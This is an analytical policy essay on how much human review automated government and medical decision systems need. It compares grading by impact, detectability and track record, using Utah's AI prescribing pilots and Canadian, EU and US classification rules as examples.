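A household that could lose its rent money needs an earlier letter and a fuller hearing than one that could lose a small supplement. Canada's levels and the single thresholds in the EU, the United States and South Korea extend this reasoning to human oversight by requiring more checking for more serious decisions. This assumes that more checking prevents more harm when the stakes are higher, which is sometimes true, but reviewers don't get better at finding errors just because the errors are more serious.

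### When reviewing a case is worth it

The earlier formula for when a reviewer reduces mistakes left out how bad each mistake is and what the review costs. With both included, case review does more good than harm when:

*d* × *e* × *H* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *C* + *r*

- *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong (*p* in the earlier formula)
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches (*c* earlier)
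- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns (*w* earlier)
- *H* is the harm of an error that goes through
- *C* is the harm of a wrongful override
- *r* is the cost of one review, including any delay

The left side is the harm that review prevents in an average case, and the right side is the harm it adds plus its cost. In the benefits example, *H* has to exceed about 2.4*C* + 50*r*, where 2.4 is the same ratio as before and 50 is the number of reviews the city pays for to prevent one wrongful withdrawal.

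Nobody can put an exact price on losing a home, but invented prices show how the condition behaves. Suppose a review costs €5 and a wrongful override costs the city €1,000 in payments it did not owe:

| Change to the benefits example | Harm of a wrongful withdrawal above which review pays |
|---|---|
| None | €2,600 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of errors instead of 40% | €1,300 |
| Reviewer overturns 1% of correct proposals instead of 5% | €700 |
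| Reviewer catches 10% of errors | €10,500 |
| System is wrong 1% of the time instead of 5% | €13,600 |
| Reviewer catches no errors | No amount is enough |

Impact enters the calculation only through *H*, which a manager can use to decide which reviewer skill to improve. With these prices, if a wrongful withdrawal does more than about €1,900 of harm, doubling the catch rate does more good than cutting wrongful overrides to 1%. Below that, cutting wrongful overrides does more good.

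But a review that catches no errors is useless, whatever the value of *H*. Suppose a tool rates whether an asylum seeker's account is credible. A wrong refusal can lead to torture or death, so any scheme based on impact should put the tool near the top. The official who reviews the rating may have only the transcript that the tool used, though, and someone wrongly sent back can rarely correct the record, so the catch rate could be close to zero without anyone knowing.

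New evidence might change that, but a second signature or a minister's approval would not. The official could ask the applicant about the doubtful passages, or the developers could test the tool on old cases in which documents later established what had happened. If neither is possible, the authority should not use the tool, however many people check it. Officials working without the tool may make just as many undetected mistakes, but the authority would have no evidence that the tool makes fewer.

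High impact is still a good reason to spend more on finding a check that works. Raising the catch rate in the benefits example from 40% to 50% prevents 50 more wrongful withdrawals a year. That is worth €100,000 if each withdrawal does €2,000 of harm, and €2 million if each does €40,000. But a law can require more oversight at higher impact without requiring anyone to measure *d*, and an organisation can then spend the money on checks that catch nothing.

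Ranking systems by severity alone also leaves out how often they are wrong. A system that errs in 10% of cases and does €1,000 of harm each time causes an average of €100 of harm per decision. One that errs in 0.1% of cases and does €50,000 of harm each time causes an average of €50. The second system would rank higher on severity, although the first does twice as much harm per decision on average.

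### Grading by detectability, reversibility or numbers

Detectability would be a better guide to the kind of oversight a system needs. It asks who is in a position to see an error:

| Where the error shows | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| In the file | A missing medical form | A reviewer who reads the case |
| Only to the affected person | A sister's loan recorded as income | A letter or telephone call before the decision takes effect |
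| Only across many cases | Twice as many errors for seasonal workers | Someone who compares outcomes between groups |
| Nowhere until the harm is done | A wrong finding that an asylum seeker is lying | Better testing before launch, or no system |

A system's mistakes can be hard to detect even when its official impact level is low. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning system at Canada's employment department that picks out employment insurance cases in which recalculating the benefit would change nothing. The Government of Canada's published assessment puts the system at Level I, which may be a fair measure of the stakes. But if staff skip the cases it picks out, a claimant whose case is wrongly skipped gets no refusal letter and has no reason to complain. Somebody would have to recalculate a random sample of the skipped cases to find out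 how often the system is wrong, and a low impact level gives the department little reason to do it.

Canada's questionnaire and the Council of Europe's guide already include reversibility as one of several factors that count towards impact. Considered separately, reversibility helps decide whether someone must check a decision before it takes effect, or whether the office can check a sample afterwards and repay everyone affected by the same fault.

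The number of people affected doesn't appear in the formula for case review, because both the harm prevented and the cost of reading files grow with every case. It matters much more for work that costs the same whatever the size of the system. Suppose an audit costs €50,000 and lets the developers cut the error rate from 5% to 4%. With 10,000 decisions a year, it prevents 100 errors in the first year, at €500 each. With 300, it prevents three, at almost €17,000 each. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat follows similar logic when it suggests that departments update their impact assessments more often if a system handles many cases or affects many clients. A small system can still do grave harm, so several offices that use the same product might share an audit that none of them could justify alone.

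### Grading by track record: Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah reduces oversight of medical AI as evidence about its performance builds up. In October 2026 the state let software from a start-up, Nolla Health, write new prescriptions for acne, for a subscription that starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The state's Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, describes three stages of review. A sister pilot, run by Legion Health, renews existing psychiatric prescriptions under similar stages, which the Utah Department of Commerce sets out:

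| | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) | Legion Health (psychiatric renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out |
| Condition for moving on | At least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops" | More than 98% agreement |
| Second stage | Doctors review prescriptions every week, after the software has issued them | Doctors review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and must agree with more than 99% |
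| Third stage | Monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions | Monthly random samples |

A hard stop is a rule that makes Nolla's software refuse a patient or pass them to a person, for example because of pregnancy or severe acne. After a serious injury or system failure, the software stops prescribing on its own and doctors go back to reviewing everything. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a doctor at any time.

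The state says a pilot has to meet the first condition across "hundreds of cases". Nolla's chief medical adviser gave smaller numbers in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, saying that doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for about the next 500. The adviser also said the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases.

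The difference matters because 100 patients is a small sample. If doctors agreed with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. The hard stops are even more difficult to test. If ten of the 100 patients should have triggered one and the software caught all ten, it could still miss up to a quarter of such cases in the long run.

Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy if doctors tend to follow the software. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, and a doctor catches 40% of the errors and never objects to a correct prescription, the doctor will agree with 96% of the prescriptions and the software will pass. If two doctors with that catch rate check independently and an objection from either counts as disagreement, agreement falls to about 94% and the software fails. The second doctor therefore makes the test stricter as well as protecting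 the patient. Careless reviewers would make the same software look better, which is a flaw in a safety test. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would fix much of this.

A good record with one task may not carry over to another either. In Utah's first prescribing pilot, software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The software could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later required 250 for each group of medicines. Under the original rule, hundreds of correct renewals of a common blood-pressure drug could have led to lighter review for a medicine the software had hardly handled.

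In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day. The reported incidents ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk when judged against the supervising clinicians' decisions, according to Hooper Lundy. That is somewhat reassuring, but those clinicians could report only the problems they noticed. An analysis in JAMA Health Forum had already pointed to limited evidence before launch and called for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

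Lighter review also makes a later decline in accuracy harder to notice. If Nolla's software wrote 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% audit would cover 20. Suppose the state raised an alarm whenever auditors found three or more errors. If the error rate tripled from 5% to 15%, perhaps after a software update, the alarm would not go off in about 40% of months, even if the auditors caught every error in their sample. The state would need to audit a larger share of prescriptions again after each update.

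Utah still uses impact to decide what it will test at all, and says it becomes less willing to test a system as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. No prescribing pilot so far covers controlled substances, and Nolla's software may treat only adults, and only with creams and other topical medicines. Legion's stricter conditions for psychiatric drugs fit the same approach.

The stages are tolerable partly because acne patients choose to join, can leave, and can see for themselves whether the cream works. A benefits office could copy the stages, but its claimants don't choose the system that assesses them. And when a claimant loses money because of an error that doesn't show in the file, the reviewer's agreement is recorded as evidence that the system was right.

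### How organisations classify their own systems

Grading by impact works only if organisations assess their own systems accurately. Canada's records give some idea of how self-assessment works in practice. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, reported that departments had published only five impact assessments at the time. It attributed the low number to the pandemic and the exclusion of older systems, but added that many institutions might not have known about the directive. By August 2024 the total had reached 22, according to the World Privacy Forum.

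In November 2025 the Government of Canada published a register of more than 400 AI systems in 42 institutions, some still at the research stage (*Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that 39%, or about 160 systems, were already in production.

The gap between 160 and 22 doesn't prove that departments skipped 138 assessments. The two counts are more than a year apart, and many of the systems summarise documents or answer questions about government websites, so they would not need an assessment. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems serve staff inside government, but an internal tool can still affect people outside it. One such tool helps border officers flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal information.

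In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa notes that departments are meant to publish their assessments on the open government portal, and that some do. Scassa suggests linking to these assessments from the register. Links could have made the gap easier to explain, because readers could see which systems had an impact level and ask about the rest. The register is also a poor guide to oversight itself, since Das and colleagues found that entries rarely mention how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures.

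The levels themselves raise another doubt. In 2023 the immigration department told parliament about its seven published assessments, more than any other department had. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) lists all seven at Level II. The tools assessed included one for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad, one for helping to process applications for privately sponsored refugees, and one for analysing "integrity trends". At Level II, the directive did not require an official to make the final decision, though the department could still choose to have one do so.

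There may be a good explanation, which is that the work-permit system on the list makes only positive findings of eligibility by itself, so an applicant has much less to fear from it than from a system that can refuse them. Designing a system this way lowers *H* directly, which is better than adding a reviewer afterwards. But if a visitor's holiday and a refugee's resettlement get the same level, nobody can use the level to decide which needs closer checking.

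Canada's rule that officials choose the lowest score when they don't know an answer also pushes levels down. Officials must supply documents to support their answers if asked, which should discourage careless answers. The penalties deter less. An official who doesn't comply can in theory lose money, but Bitar and colleagues report that the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. The immigration department said in 2023 that nobody there had been found in breach, and that it had received a perfect score in a government review of compliance. A department could get that score by filing every form on time, even if it had rated every system a level too low.

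Ontario's experience suggests that rules about testing also need someone to enforce them. The province plans to use facial recognition to verify people's identities before they can use some online services, and its AI rules cover how such systems must be tested. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario in May 2026, reported that the ministry had not addressed gaps in the vendor's test reports and called for more testing for bias.

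People also disagree about who may take a system off the high-risk list. Under Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, even if it serves a listed use, as long as it poses no significant risk of harm. For example, the system may perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The provider has to document its reasoning. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

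The exemption has a sensible purpose, because software that turns scanned letters into text shouldn't be subject to the same duties as software that recommends stopping a benefit. The objection is that a preparatory step can settle the outcome. A provider might describe a tool that sorts bank transfers into "income" and "other" as preparatory, and the exemption could then apply unless the authorities treated the sorting as profiling. The mistake about the sister's loan happens during that sorting. The provider also decides whether the exemption applies, and it saves money if it does.

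The American memorandum M-25-21 has a similar structure. It lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can conclude that a particular system with a listed use does not meet the definition. An agency's list of the waivers its chief AI officer has granted shows the public which safeguards the agency has dropped from systems it calls high-impact, but not which other systems should have had that label.

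A government could test whether organisations underrate their systems by having a second team score a random sample of projects without seeing the first scores. Neither a cluster of Level II scores nor a generous exemption proves that they do. If the two teams disagreed on the level of one project in four, the levels would be too unreliable to decide who gets a human decision. If the second team usually gave higher levels, somebody outside the department should do the scoring.

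### What a designer can know before launch

Defenders of grading by impact have a good practical reply. An official can work out before launch that a system could take away someone's home, but can't yet know how many errors reviewers will catch in daily work, because a new system has no track record. If oversight rules had to wait for those figures, the first claimants would have the least protection. Impact is also easier to explain to the public than a rate of agreement, and harder for an organisation to make look better than it is.

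Morally, a person who may lose their home also deserves to have someone hear their side, even if the hearing seldom changes the result. The formula leaves this out unless *H* includes it. Job seekers in the experiment valued an appeal about equally at low and high error rates, which suggests that many people would want *H* to include it.

The practical reply is strongest for track records and weaker for detection. A trial on old files before launch, as Green's view calls for, would give a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch the system's errors and how often they override it wrongly. The estimate would probably be optimistic, because reviewers may be more careful in a trial than in daily work, so a bad result would be especially informative.

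A system's impact on rights isn't always obvious in advance, as FRA's interviews about benefits systems suggest. An organisation could complete every part of an impact assessment and still overlook the most serious harm its system can do.

A city can use the two kinds of evidence in order. At first, when little else is known, impact would set the amount of review, so if a system could lead to people losing their homes, reviewers would check every decision before it took effect. From the first week, the city would also plant errors and adjust the review based on how many the reviewers caught. If they caught most of them, the city could move some of their time to the cases where they help most. If they caught almost none, it would have to suspend the system until it found a check that worked, because the same high impact that justified reviewing every case would make it unacceptable to continue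 without effective review.
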